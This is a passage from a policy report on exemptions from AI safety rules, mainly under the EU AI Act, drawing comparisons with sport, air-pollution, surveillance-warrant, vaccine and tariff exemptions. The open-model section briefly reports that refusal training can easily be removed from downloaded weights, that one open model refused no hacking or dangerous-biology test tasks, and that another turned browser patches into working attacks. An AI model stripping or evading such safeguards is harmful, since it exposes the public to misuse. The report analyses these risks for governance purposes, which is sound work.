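The lack of review harms people outside the agency. In an example from Constantino and van der Linden, an AI tool that searches public information flags the wrong person. The agency obtains a warrant, builds a profile and passes the case to prosecutors. The person then has to fight a charge without knowing that software caused it. An outside tester might have found the fault before anyone used the tool. The case for the exemption is stronger where delay leads to deaths. Some people also argue that AI can improve military decisions, in which case it would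 be irresponsible not to use it.

### Why nobody can count the abuse

The public knows of some military uses of AI. Constantino and van der Linden cite press reports on Lavender, software that generated targets for Israeli strikes in Gaza, and on facial recognition in the war in Ukraine. Neither Israel nor Ukraine is in the EU, so these cases don't show how often European agencies or suppliers misuse Article 2(3).

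To estimate that, a researcher would need a list of the systems that suppliers and agencies treat as exempt, and would need to find out how a sample of them is used. No such list exists, whereas sport records its exemptions in a database.

The people harmed seldom know enough to complain. A traveller searched at a border cannot tell whether an exempt system or an officer picked her out. Agency staff may know, but they can face prosecution for disclosing it.

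Leaks and scandals reveal individual cases but don't show how common they are. Vogiatzoglou cites the scandal over Pegasus, spyware that infects phones, as an example of governments using broad claims of national security to avoid EU oversight. If journalists exposed ten such cases, those could be half of all improper uses or one in a thousand. Misuse might also appear more common in a country with a free press than in one where nobody dares to investigate.

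### Air pollution and national security

Outsiders can examine some US national security exemptions in some detail, although these concern air pollution, not AI. The Clean Air Act lets the president exempt a facility from a limit on toxic pollutants for up to two years. According to the EPA's *Clean Air Act Section 112 Presidential Exemption Information*, the technology needed to meet the limit must be unavailable, and the exemption must be in the interests of national security. The president can extend the exemption for up to two more years.

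No president had used this power in the 55 years since Congress created it, according to *A Free Pass to Polluters* by NRDC, an environmental group that is suing over the exemptions. On 12 March 2025 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) invited facilities covered by nine recent rules to apply by the end of the month. They only had to send an email. ProPublica, a non-profit news organisation, obtained more than 3,000 pages of the correspondence through public records requests.

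ProPublica reported that by mid-July 2026 the president had exempted about 200 facilities in 39 states and Puerto Rico, including 71 coal-fired power plants. Few applicants appear to have been refused, but nobody can calculate a refusal rate because the White House has not announced decisions for three of the industries it invited to apply. Companies in those industries and the people who live near them have to wait, whereas athletes can treat silence as a refusal and appeal.

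Some of the requests fit the legal criteria poorly. One came from a Pennsylvania power plant that burns coal waste and uses much of its electricity to mine bitcoin. Its manager wrote that keeping the plant's costs low was important "for the security of the United States", and the president approved the request 11 days later. The mining company Freeport-McMoRan argued that new controls at its Arizona copper smelter would cost hundreds of millions of dollars and reduce emissions very little. That may be a good argument for changing the rule, but it doesn't show that the technology is unavailable, as the criteria require.

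Another exemption was meant to protect the supply of sterile medical equipment. According to NRDC's *CleanAIRE NC et al. v. Trump et al*, it covered a plant that sterilises spices and nuts. ProPublica found that the president had also exempted a factory in Alabama that may not exist.

The White House says that the rules required technology that doesn't exist and would have shut down critical industries. Its proclamation on chemical plants, *Regulatory Relief for Certain Stationary Sources to Promote American Chemical Manufacturing Security*, describes domestic production as essential to "military readiness, public health, and national preparedness". The connection is plausible for some plants, such as those of Formosa Plastics, which pointed out that its product goes into blood bags. The claim about technology is weaker, at least for coal, because several power companies had said publicly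 that they were already installing the necessary controls.

The EPA employs people who could have judged whether the technology was available, but the agency told ProPublica that it played no role in the decisions and only forwarded the emails. The equivalent in sport would be sending an athlete's application to the head of her federation without any doctor reading it.

The exemptions have been hard to challenge in court. Community and environmental groups have sued five times. In one case, the U.S. government argues in its *Government Response Plaintiff Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) that the Clean Air Act bars review of the president's proclamation and that a court may not order relief against the president. In September 2025 a judge paused the case about coal plants for six months, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Air Alliance Houston v. Trump*. The administration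 rolled back the coal rule itself in February 2026, before the six months ended.

Most of this evidence became public through records laws and lawsuits, not because the exemption required it. The American Public Power Association noted that the EPA's list of 47 exempted coal facilities left out the grounds for each exemption. The Environmental Defense Fund's *Trump EPA Political Appointees Scrambled to Offer Free Pass to Pollute* reports that the group had to sue for the agency's internal records. Still, outsiders had the facilities' names and could compare the companies' applications with what the law required. Under Article 2(3), they get neither. The pollution cases show how far officials can stretch a national security test when no expert has to agree. They can't show how often spy agencies exaggerate, since these were ordinary commercial plants with little to keep secret.

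### How judges review secret warrants

Britain reviews some national security decisions before they take effect. Under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, a minister who wants to let an intelligence agency intercept someone's communications must normally get approval from a judicial commissioner, who is a serving or former senior judge. The commissioner reads the secret application and considers whether the warrant is necessary and proportionate. A commissioner who refuses must give written reasons, and the minister can then ask the head of the commissioners to decide.

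In an urgent case the minister can issue the warrant first, but a commissioner must review it within three working days. If the commissioner refuses to approve it, the warrant ends, and the commissioner can order the agency to destroy what it collected.

The head of the commissioners must report each year how many warrants ministers issued, how many the commissioners considered and how many they approved. The government can remove sensitive passages before publishing the report. These totals let the public see how often the commissioners refuse warrants without learning who was under surveillance. As with medical exemptions, though, a refusal rate alone can't show whether the reviewers decide well.

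The British system has two weaknesses as a check on government claims. The commissioner normally hears only the government's side, because the target can't know about the application. The commissioner also applies the principles that courts use to review official decisions, which generally leave the government some room for judgement. The commissioner may therefore accept a minister's weak argument if it is not unreasonable.

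Approving a warrant also doesn't establish that an agency's software works. A judge may correctly decide that officers need someone's messages, and a faulty program may then misread them. The act requires a commissioner's approval for an agency to keep certain large datasets, mostly about people the agency has no interest in. That requirement comes closer to regulating AI, because agencies can use such data to train models.

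Reviewers can examine the software too. Constantino and van der Linden cite a 2021 report by CTIVD, the Dutch committee that oversees the intelligence services, on automated tools for searching open sources. The committee can inspect the services' secret work and still publish a report on the kind of software they use.

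## Does the exemption for open models serve its purpose?

The EU's exemption for open models only partly serves its purpose. It spares small developers some paperwork, and outsiders can examine an open model far more easily than an intelligence agency's software. But a published model reveals little about its training data or the tests its developer ran, which much of the paperwork would have covered. And if a regulator later finds that a developer should not have been exempt, it can't undo the release, because everyone who downloaded the model still has a copy.

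### What the act waives

The AI Act has separate exemptions for open-source systems and open-source models. The exemption for systems, Article 2(12), waives very little because it doesn't cover high-risk systems or those under the act's bans or transparency rules (artificialintelligenceact.eu), and nearly all of the act's duties for AI systems apply to those groups. A volunteer who gives away a program for screening job applicants will still have to meet the high-risk duties when those duties take effect in December 2027.

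Article 53(2), on general-purpose models, matters more. It exempts providers of open models from preparing documentation for regulators and for companies that build on the model, and Article 54(6) exempts those based outside the EU from appointing a representative there. They must still have a copyright policy and a training-data summary because, according to *Recital 104*, an open licence does not necessarily reveal what the model was trained on. Neither exemption applies to models with systemic risk.

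According to guidelines from the European Commission (2025), open models are exempt because they can contribute to research, innovation and economic growth, and because a model is already transparent if its weights, architecture and instructions for use are public.

The second reason is weaker. The waived documentation covers how the developer trained and tested the model and what those tests found. People who download the weights can run new tests, but they can't work out from the weights how the developer selected its data or which dangers it noticed before release.

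### Which licences qualify

| Condition | Compatible with the exemption | Disqualifies the model |
|---|---|---|
| Licence | Crediting the author; sharing modified versions on the same terms; proportionate safety restrictions | Research-only or non-commercial use; a ban on redistribution; a separate licence above a certain number of users |
| Money | Optional paid support or premium versions | Fees for commercial use; access only through the provider's own paid or advertising-funded site |
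| Published material | Weights, architecture and usage information, including capabilities and limitations | Any of these missing |

These conditions come from the European Commission's guidelines. Only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the act authoritatively, but the Commission will base its enforcement on the guidelines, according to its *General FAQ*.

The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in 2025 under the MIT licence, which passes the licence test. Anyone may use, change, share or sell the model as long as they keep the copyright notice. RedMonk (2026), a software industry analyst firm, calls a model "fully open" only if it has a recognised open-source licence such as MIT or Apache, and treats other downloadable models as merely open-weight.

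Meta's licence for its Llama 4 models fails the Commission's test. The licence is free for most users, but a company whose products had more than 700 million monthly users when Meta released the models must ask Meta for a separate one. This clause affects only a handful of giant companies and makes little difference to a small European developer. The test is strict here, but anyone can apply it by reading the licence, without guessing what Meta intended. A regulator often has to guess at intentions when a developer claims to be doing research.

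A provider can also sell access to a model without losing the exemption, as long as the weights are free. Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, announced Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October 2026 and promised to release the weights by 4 November. Franzen (2026) called the licence open in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, but whatever it permits, the exemption could not have applied before the weights were public.

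### Open-washing

Open-washing means calling a model open while withholding the data, documentation or rights that the word implies. To measure it, Liesenfeld and Dingemanse scored more than 45 text and image systems on 14 aspects of openness, from training data to licensing, in *Rethinking Open Source Generative AI* (2024). They found that many systems described as open source were "open weight" at best. They also warned against judging openness by a single feature such as the licence, because a developer could provide that feature and withhold everything else.

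More recent figures fit that warning. *Free, Open, and Untouchable?* (Cerqueira Da Costa, 2026) cites a review of Chinese open models in which 97% had permissive licences but only 12% disclosed basic information about their training data. The paper does not give the number of models reviewed.

The exemption doesn't require a provider to publish its training data, although Cerqueira Da Costa treats the missing data as a failure to meet the act's definition of open source. A provider that keeps the data secret can still qualify, but it may break the separate duty to publish a summary of the data. For models that were on the market before August 2025, that duty doesn't apply until August 2027. Much of what researchers call open-washing is therefore compatible with the exemption, so the 12% figure isn't the rate of improper exemptions.

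He also argues that regulators cannot verify what providers declare. He is right about the computing used in training, which outsiders can only estimate, but the licence and the weights are public. A regulator could check those two conditions for every well-known open model in a few days, though nobody has to tell it about the less well-known ones.

### Whether open models deserve relief

Open models have benefits that closed ones can't easily match. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a study by Britain's AI Security Institute, mentions privacy, low cost and stability. A hospital can run an open model on its own computers without sending patient records to anyone, and the developer can't later change or withdraw it. Some safety research also requires access to the weights.

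Outsiders can test an open model without asking its developer. AISI and SaferAI, a non-profit, both tested GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai. SaferAI found that the model refused none of the hacking or potentially dangerous biology tasks it was given, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Z.ai might not have published that result itself.

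Open models also help keep prices down, for criminals as well as for legitimate users. AISI estimated that a long simulated cyberattack cost about $85 to run with two of Anthropic's closed models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although the DeepSeek model did not get as far.

The arguments for open models don't by themselves justify waiving the documentation, since a developer could publish its weights and write the documentation too. The waiver makes most sense for a non-profit or a group of volunteers that earns nothing from its model and can't afford lawyers. But the exemption depends on the licence, not the developer's means, so Amazon could claim it on the same terms as volunteers.

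Large companies probably don't need the exemption to encourage them to release open models. Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers three days after it unveiled Kimi K3 in July 2026, because demand had exceeded its computing capacity. *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) suggests that releasing the weights could spread the model far beyond Moonshot's computers and help it compete with American companies. Given that potential benefit, the cost of European paperwork is unlikely to have affected Moonshot's decision.

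The main argument against open models is misuse. A company that runs a closed model can watch for suspicious requests, block them and ban the user. It loses all of these options when it publishes the weights. AISI calls the result a "persistent and irreversible risk of misuse" for models with dangerous capabilities.

Research by Epoch AI already gives some evidence of what such misuse could look like. The group's list of findings, *Open-weight models*, reports that GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes. The model succeeded for six releases, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each. A criminal could download the same model.

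Technical documentation would not stop that criminal, so the danger of misuse is a better argument against releasing certain models than against exempting them from documentation. The duties that address misuse, such as testing for serious dangers and reducing them, apply only to systemic-risk models, which can't have the exemption. These duties therefore cover the most dangerous open models only if those models are classified as systemic-risk.

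### What a three-month gap means for the exemption

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares each leading open-weight model with the first publicly available closed model to reach its score on an index of general ability. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose score Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind. Companies may have had better unreleased models, which would make the true gap larger.

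| Source | Date | Ability measured | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General | 4 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | December 2026 | General | About 3 months |

The methods differ, so the table doesn't show that the gap in hacking grew between July and October. In earlier tests on models from 2025, AISI found a gap of 6 to 10 months.

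Measured in months, the gap in general ability between open and closed models has not clearly narrowed since the act came into force in August 2024. Raschka puts Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released a few days earlier, at only 71 days behind. Open models were weaker when the EU drafted the exemption mainly because all models were weaker. A three-month lag mattered much less when even the best closed model couldn't do much damage.

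In April 2026, AISI saw some of its largest jumps in hacking ability in two closed models. One was Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave only to selected organisations. At a lag of six to seven months, an open model would have caught up in October or November, and its users would not have been vetted. AISI cautions that its results don't predict whether open models will repeat those jumps.

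In principle, the act denies the exemption to the strongest open models. Kimi K3, on which K3.1 Pro is based, uses about 104 billion of its 2.78 trillion parameters at a time, according to *Kimi K3.1 Pro 출시* (2026), a Korean summary of Moonshot's announcement. By the usual rule of thumb, it would pass the limit of 10²⁵ operations after about 16 trillion tokens of training data. Moonshot probably used more than that for such a large model, so the act presumably classes it as a systemic-risk model regardless of its licence.

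But developers can rebut the presumption. A systemic-risk model is one whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, so the developer of an open model that is several months behind could argue that it doesn't match them. If the Commission agreed, the developer could claim the exemption. This definition also makes it harder for the Commission to classify a model below the limit as a systemic risk. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough for consumer hardware caught up with the frontier within a year or less. A model could therefore be able to break into a company's network and still be too far behind the most advanced models to count as a systemic risk, although the Commission can also consider its impact.

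A relative test has some merit. If closed models have had a dangerous skill for six months, defenders have had that long to use those models to find and fix weaknesses. AISI describes this gap as time to prepare, but it only helps organisations that use it. A bank's early access to a better model does not protect a small hospital that updates its software once a year.

### A release that nobody can reverse

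Sport has nothing comparable to the release of an open model. If WADA withdraws an athlete's exemption, she has to stop taking the drug or risk a ban, and the drug eventually leaves her body. If the Commission decided that an open model had never qualified for its exemption, it could demand the missing documentation and fine the provider. The provider could remove the model from its website but couldn't delete the copies on other people's computers.

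Developers can't control where a released model goes. Meta declined to release some of its models in the EU, but Cerqueira Da Costa points out that Europeans could easily download them from another site.

Users can also remove a model's safeguards. AISI notes that anyone with the weights can often easily undo the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests. The person who does so will rarely have any duties as the provider of a general-purpose model. Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a model normally becomes its provider only if the modification takes more than a third of the computation used to train the original. For a model trained with 9 × 10²⁴ operations, that would be 3 × 10²⁴, far more than it takes to remove refusals. The threshold is reasonable for the many people who adapt models for harmless purposes, and criminals would ignore the duties anyway. But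 it means the rules depend almost entirely on what the original developer does before release.

Moonshot took one such precaution with Kimi K3.1 Pro by removing hacking data before it released the weights, as Constantin reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). The model's score on the company's own test of exploiting software flaws fell from 90.5% to 81.0%, according to the Korean summary. Removing data is harder to reverse than a trained refusal because the user has to teach the model something it never learned. But the model kept about nine-tenths of its score, and a determined group could train it further on hacking data.

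The EU also has less power over foreign developers who give their models away. Cerqueira Da Costa argues that a company with no office, assets or revenue in Europe can ignore a fine, as the facial recognition company Clearview AI has done with about €100 million in data protection fines. He puts DeepSeek and Moonshot in this group. Moonshot may not belong there, because it charges for access to its models and would have revenue to lose if it has paying customers in Europe. Still, the exemption makes the problem slightly worse, because it frees foreign providers from appointing the representative whom a regulator would contact first.

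The harm from a mistaken exemption also depends on which other models are already available. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, agrees with Western cybersecurity agencies that it is no longer possible to keep powerful hacking abilities from malicious users. If he is right, one more open model of similar ability adds little danger. The first open model to reach a new level of ability changes what criminals can do. A regulator that reviews such a model six months after its release can still punish the developer, but by then another company will probably have released one just as capable.

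## Which findings from sport carry over to AI?

The evidence from sport on how people obtain improper exemptions carries over to AI fairly well, but the figures on how many athletes have exemptions and how often those athletes win do not.

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reports that critics of proposals to govern AI like nuclear technology often object that the two are too different. Sport is even less like AI. One way to test the comparison is to look for sport's patterns in fields that resemble neither sport nor AI, such as California's school vaccination rules and US tariffs on Chinese goods, which both have good data on exemptions. A pattern that appears in all three probably comes from how exemptions work rather than from anything peculiar to athletes.

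### How AI differs from sport

The most important difference is that sport has a drug test and AI has no equivalent. An athlete who uses a banned steroid without an exemption may fail the test, so she has a reason to apply for one. No comparable test shows that a company trained a commercial model under a research exemption. Cloud computing companies could report large training runs, much as banks report suspicious payments, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that computing on a developer's own premises involves no intermediary. The lack of a test counts heavily against copying sport's system, because a company has little reason to ask permission for something nobody can detect.

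Each TUE covers one athlete and one treatment, so a committee's mistake benefits only one person. A loosely worded AI carve-out benefits every company that fits the wording. Individual review would be easy for the most capable models, since few companies build them, but much harder for the many small products that might be exempted from the EU's high-risk class.

An improper TUE mainly harms rivals, who may lose a medal. An improper AI exemption can harm job applicants, patients or people whose computers are hacked, who never agreed to take part and may not learn what went wrong. Wrongly refusing an exemption can damage an athlete's health, but it usually only costs a company money. Both differences are reasons for stricter tests in AI than in sport, except where the exemption itself protects people.

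Sports authorities can also correct a mistaken exemption when it expires. Most AI exemptions could have an end date too, though that would not help with an open-weight model.

Privacy is a weaker objection to openness when the applicant is a company rather than an athlete. The US government posted requests for exclusions from the China tariffs online, and companies still filed 52,747 of them, which suggests that publicity doesn't necessarily deter companies from applying.

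The last difference, between an independent regulator and a state that exempts itself, is not clear-cut. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that exemptions for defence and national security recur across the AI laws it examined. The rules that apply instead are often unpublished, so outsiders can't tell whether any exist. But sport has also had trouble with governments. According to Tomic and Schmidt, Russia's state-sponsored doping scheme showed that the regulatory system was inadequate. National anti-doping organisations were still arguing for their own operational independence in iNADO's *Independence of the Doping Control Process* (2026). Sport therefore has no proven method for handling exemption requests from the state itself. Britain's review of secret warrants is a better model for that.

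### Vaccination exemptions in California

California requires children to have certain vaccines before they start school. Parents could once refuse because of their personal beliefs. After a measles outbreak centred on Disneyland, the state passed a law in 2015 that ended this option from the 2016 school year. A child could still get a medical exemption with only a form or letter from a doctor.

The share of kindergarten pupils with all required vaccines rose from 92.8% to 95.1%, according to *Medical vaccine exemptions increase after elimination of nonmedical exemptions* (Dinh and Carr, 2018). But medical exemptions also rose, from 931 children in 2015 to 4,812 in 2018, according to California Health & Human Services' *Senate Bill 276 and Senate Bill 714*. In 2019, California passed a second law to have doctors' decisions reviewed. The later figures in this table come from the California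 Department of Public Health's *Kindergarten Immunization Assessment, 2024-2025*.

| Autumn of entry | Rules in force | Medical exemptions | Other exempt pupils without all vaccines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Personal-belief exemptions allowed | 0.2% | Category did not exist |
| 2018 | Personal-belief exemptions banned | 0.9% | More than 0.5% |
| 2022 | State reviews medical exemptions | 0.2% | 2.3% |
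| 2024 | State reviews medical exemptions | 0.1% | 3.1% |

The pupils in the last column study at home, take a public independent study course without classroom teaching, or receive special education services.

Some parents replaced personal-belief exemptions with medical ones after the ban. Counties that had used personal-belief exemptions most had the largest increases in medical exemptions, according to Infection Control Today. The Los Angeles Times (2019) reported that doctors had written exemptions for eczema and food allergies. One doctor wrote nearly a third of the medical exemptions in San Diego's main school district, according to Axios' *California kindergarteners have low rate of vaccine-exemptions* (2023). Local health officers told researchers they were frustrated at having no authority to refuse exemptions, and some were concerned about doctors charging fees for them.

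But not all of the new exemptions were improper. Some children with a genuine medical reason had probably used a personal-belief exemption because it was easier to get, and needed a medical one only after the ban. The 2015 law also made medical exemptions easier to get by letting doctors consider family medical history.

Banning one kind of exemption does not always drive people to another. New York banned non-medical exemptions from school vaccine rules in June 2019. Correira, Kamstra and colleagues (2024), in *School Vaccine Coverage and Medical Exemption Uptake*, followed 3,632 schools outside New York City from 2012 to 2022 and found that medical exemptions fell by about 0.1 percentage points in the first year after the ban. They suggest that this was because New York, unlike California, tightened the definition of a medical exemption and required more documentation shortly after the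 ban. The study can't prove that the tighter rules were the reason, because it had no comparison state and the pandemic began during the first school year under the new law.

California's review system has applied to new medical exemptions since 2021. Doctors must file them in a state database, and a state physician or nurse examines them if the school's vaccination rate is below 95% or unreported, or if the doctor has written five or more exemptions in a year. Only a physician can revoke an exemption. Parents can appeal a revocation to an independent panel of physicians, and the child stays in school during the appeal.

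The fall from 0.9% to 0.1% is good evidence that central review reduces exemptions. Kindergarten is a useful place to look for the effect because a child entering it needs a new exemption, even if they had one from before the law. The threat of punishment probably also helped reduce them, since a doctor whose exemptions repeatedly fall below the standard of care can lose the right to write them, and the state can report them to the medical board.

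However, review may have pushed some families towards another exemption. The other exempt pupils made up only 0.5% of the total in 2016, and their share has risen steadily since. Paul Delamater, a geographer who projected the effects of both laws, advised policymakers to "make sure they do not provide alternate pathways to avoid vaccination", according to the Carolina Population Center's *Recent changes in California vaccine exemption laws projected to have limited effect*. The share of pupils with all required vaccines was back down to 93.7% in 2024, although the figures are harder to compare because the state has required a second dose of chickenpox vaccine since 2019.

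The families who lost medical exemptions would account for less than a third of this growth even if all of them had switched. Medical exemptions fell by 0.8 percentage points after 2018, while the other category grew by 2.6 points between 2016 and 2024. Nearly three-quarters of the pupils in that category were in public independent study, which expanded during the pandemic, so many families may have chosen it for other reasons. *Evaluation of Trends in Homeschooling Rates After Elimination of Nonmedical Exemptions* found no increase in homeschooling associated with the 2015 law, but its data end in 2020.

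Central review may also have caused wrongful refusals. In 2015 parents who objected to vaccines had an easier exemption, so few of them needed to invent an illness. That year's rate of 0.2% is a rough estimate of genuine need, and perhaps a low one. The 2024 rate is half that, although both figures are rounded and the true gap could be small. According to The Daily Signal, a conservative outlet, the paediatrician Richard Fox told a committee considering a bill to loosen the rules that he refuses every request because he routinely sees doctors lose their licences. One doctor's testimony can't show how common this is, but the state reviews only the exemptions that doctors write, so a doctor can avoid review by writing none.

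The Australian state of Victoria had a similar experience. It introduced a vaccination requirement in 2016, found that doctors were granting fraudulent exemptions, and stopped accepting their letters in 2017. It now recognises only exemptions recorded in a central register, according to *Medical exemptions to mandatory vaccinations*. The same article cites research in which up to a quarter of healthcare providers in four American states would have granted an exemption without a valid medical reason.

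### Political donations and tariff exclusions

In 2018 the United States began imposing tariffs on Chinese goods, and companies could ask the US Trade Representative to exclude particular products. The office said it was more likely to agree if the tariff would significantly harm American interests, no substitute was available outside China, or the product was not strategically important to China.

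Fotak, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *The Political Economy of Tariff Exemption Grants*, tested whether political connections also mattered. They matched the requests to companies' donations and lobbying in the 2016 election cycle, about two years before the tariffs, so the companies are unlikely to have spent the money to get exclusions. The government approved 1,022 (14.6%) of the 7,015 requests from publicly traded companies in their main sample.

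They used a probit model, which estimates how each factor changes the probability of approval while holding the others constant. The other factors included company size and profitability, industry, product type and the official criteria.

| One standard deviation more of | Change in the chance of approval |
|---|---|
| Donations to Republicans, who held the presidency | +3.94 percentage points |
| Donations to Democrats | −3.40 percentage points |
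| Lobbying | +2.15 percentage points |

A standard deviation measures how widely the companies differed. For Republican donations, it was about $6 per million dollars of assets, or roughly $54,000 for a near-median company with $9 billion in assets. A donation of that size would be associated with a rise in the chance of approval from 14.6% to about 18.5%. Fotak and colleagues estimate that an approval added about $51 million to the median company's market value, and that political spending produced a net 94 additional approvals.

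The donation results held up when the researchers excluded strongly Republican states, excluded the industries that gave most to Republicans, or accounted for each company's number of employees. The lobbying result is weaker because it was no longer statistically significant when they compared companies within the same state. Donors may also differ from other companies in ways the study didn't account for, and the researchers note in their summary for the Cato Institute that it covers a single administration.

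Fotak and colleagues' conclusion that the official criteria mattered more than politics is harder to accept. It rests on a list of products strategically important to China. In their model, requests for exclusions were 67 percentage points less likely to succeed if the product was on the list, and they write that such requests almost never succeeded. This contradicts their own summary figures, which imply that about 23% of these requests succeeded, compared with 9% of the others. The findings on donations don't depend on the list, since they also appear in a version of the model without it.

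Fotak and colleagues ran a similar test on 14,671 requests for exclusions from the steel and aluminium tariffs and found no link with political spending. The Commerce Department handled those requests, the public could comment on them, and an inspector general oversaw the process. They attribute the result to this stronger oversight and transparency. That is plausible, but the government approved almost 89% of the steel and aluminium requests, so officials had less opportunity to favour anyone. Publishing the requests can't have been enough by itself, because requests in the China programme were public too.

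### Sorting the findings

| Finding from sport | Evidence from the other fields | Does it carry over to AI? |
|---|---|---|
| People denied one option turn to another that is easier to get | California supports it; New York shows it is avoidable | Yes, with support |
| Applicants find experts who will back a weak claim | California and Victoria | Yes, with support |
| Officials favour some applicants | China tariffs, but not steel and aluminium | Yes, with support |
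| Central review reduces doubtful exemptions | California, possibly with more wrongful refusals | Yes, but probably with less effect |
| Applicants with more resources get more exemptions | No clear effect of company size in the tariff study | By analogy only |
| Claims made after the event are less reliable | None | By analogy only |
| People gain from conduct just outside the period a rule covers | None | By analogy only |
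| Exemption holders win about as often as others | None | No |
| Few people have exemptions, and committees refuse few | Rates differ widely between programmes | No |

The finding about substitution matters most to anyone who wants to narrow an AI exemption. Some baseball players probably switched to exempted stimulants when the league banned amphetamines. Similarly, if the EU abolished its exemption for scientific research, a laboratory could still rely on the separate exemption for work before release. US agencies already prefer to reclassify AI, which is easier, and they do so far more often than they report waivers.

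A cyclist or a Californian parent with a weak claim to an exemption had to find a willing doctor. A company that relies on the EU's exemption from the high-risk class writes the assessment itself and doesn't need an outside expert. Weak claims are therefore likely to be at least as big a problem in AI.

Favouritism is a risk only where an official decides whether to grant an exemption, so it applies to few AI exemptions at present. It would matter more if governments required applications in place of self-judged exemptions. Cycling's governing body protected Lance Armstrong because it needed a star, and a government that wants its AI companies to lead the world has a similar reason to be lenient. According to the tariff study, officials may also wrongly refuse exemptions to punish companies that supported their opponents.

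The evidence for central review should be treated with more caution. In baseball, the total number of exemptions did not fall when an independent administrator took over in 2008. California's system had a much clearer effect, but schools there check a child's vaccination record before admission, so parents can't ignore the rule. Customs officers similarly enforce tariffs, and drug testers enforce the rules in sport. Many AI rules have no such check, so a strict reviewer might receive few applications because companies had decided to ignore the rule rather than apply for an exemption.

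Athletes from large, mostly wealthy teams have exemptions more often, and large AI companies can likewise afford lawyers to argue that a rule doesn't apply to them. In the tariff study, size made no clear difference to a company's chances of an exemption. But the sample contained only publicly traded companies, which left out most small businesses, so the study doesn't settle whether large companies have an advantage.

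The other two analogies rest on similar incentives. A company that has had an accident knows which exemption would excuse it, just as an athlete who has failed a test knows which drug she must explain. A company can also benefit from a model it developed before most of the AI Act's duties applied, as a cyclist can benefit in a race from a steroid injection he received legally in training, though the company must still comply when it releases the model.

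The medal counts don't carry over to AI, because they measure whether a drug gave athletes an advantage over their rivals. The low rates of exemption and refusal don't carry over either. The same administration ran two tariff programmes, yet officials approved 14.6% of the requests sampled from one and almost 89% of those sampled from the other. When similar programmes vary this much, we can't use a refusal rate from sport to predict how many AI companies would deserve the exemptions they claim.

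## How should an exemption from an AI safety rule be designed?

An exemption from an AI safety rule should have a stated purpose and an end date, and it should leave in place the duties that protect outsiders. A company should have to claim it before starting the work. Where a mistake could do serious harm, an independent reviewer should also have to approve it. Not every exemption needs all of this, because for a harmless product, applying could be a greater burden than following the rule.

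### Narrowing the rule instead

If nearly everyone who asks for an exemption deserves one, the rule is probably too broad, and narrowing it would save them from having to apply. WADA did this when it took some asthma inhalers off the banned list.

The EU narrowed parts of the AI Act in July 2026. Software in a product now counts as a "safety component" only if its purpose is to prevent or reduce a danger, or if its failure would endanger people or property. A feature that only adds convenience usually does not count. According to Osborne Clarke's text of the new Article 2(13), the Commission can also limit duties that duplicate those in other product laws, as long as overall protection does not fall.

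But a narrower rule applies to everyone, including companies the drafter never thought about, and it can be easy to avoid. Yew and colleagues give the example of the EU's rules on genetically modified crops, which seed producers avoided by using radiation and chemicals to create plants with similar qualities. An exemption is better when the need for it varies from case to case or is likely to be temporary, as when a hospital needs an unapproved diagnostic tool during an epidemic.

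### A category or a purpose

The drafter can exempt a category, such as companies with revenue below $500 million, or require each applicant to show that it serves the exemption's purpose. Categories are easier to check and more predictable, but a company can redesign its product to fit one. Yew and colleagues describe a small 2001 Chrysler whose wheel spacing made it a "light truck" under American environmental rules, which were looser for trucks. Because imported trucks were taxed, Chrysler imported the vehicles as passenger cars and then removed the rear seats. A test based on how buyers used the vehicle would have been harder to evade.

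A purpose test is harder to apply because the regulator has to judge what a company is trying to do. The regulator could require evidence of the purpose, such as a research plan written before the work starts. Yew and colleagues recommend using technical standards to add criteria that keep the AI Act's exemptions close to their original aims. For example, a standard could specify what a developer must publish to count as open source. This is sensible, but standards take years to develop. According to the preamble to the *Digital Omnibus on AI*, their late arrival is part of the reason the compliance burden was heavier than expected. The main criteria should therefore be in the law itself.

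### Self-judged, notified or approved

Suppose 1,000 companies want an exemption and 800 of them meet its purpose. If each company decides for itself whether it qualifies, all 1,000 take it, and 20% of the exemptions are improper. A reviewer who approves 95% of the genuine applicants and 20% of the others would grant 800 exemptions, of which 5% are improper, and would refuse 40 companies that meet the purpose.

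| | Self-judged | Reviewed | Reviewed, with more false applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine applicants | 800 | 800 | 800 |
| False applicants | 200 | 200 | 800 |
| Genuine applicants approved | 800 | 760 | 760 |
| False applicants approved | 200 | 40 | 160 |
| Improper share of exemptions | 20% | 5% | 17% |
| Wrongful refusals | 0 | 40 | 40 |

The reviewer prevents 160 improper exemptions but wrongly refuses 40 companies. This is worthwhile if an improper exemption does, on average, more than a quarter as much harm as a wrongful refusal. That may not be true for software that deletes duplicate job applications, but it almost certainly is for a model that can break into computer networks.

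The last column shows what could happen if applying were easy and a false claim carried no penalty. With 800 false applicants instead of 200, the share of improper exemptions under the same reviewer is almost as large as it was under self-judgment at the start. To get back to 5%, the reviewer would have to approve only one false applicant in 20, without refusing any more genuine ones. Discouraging false applications with audits and penalties is probably easier than finding a reviewer that good.

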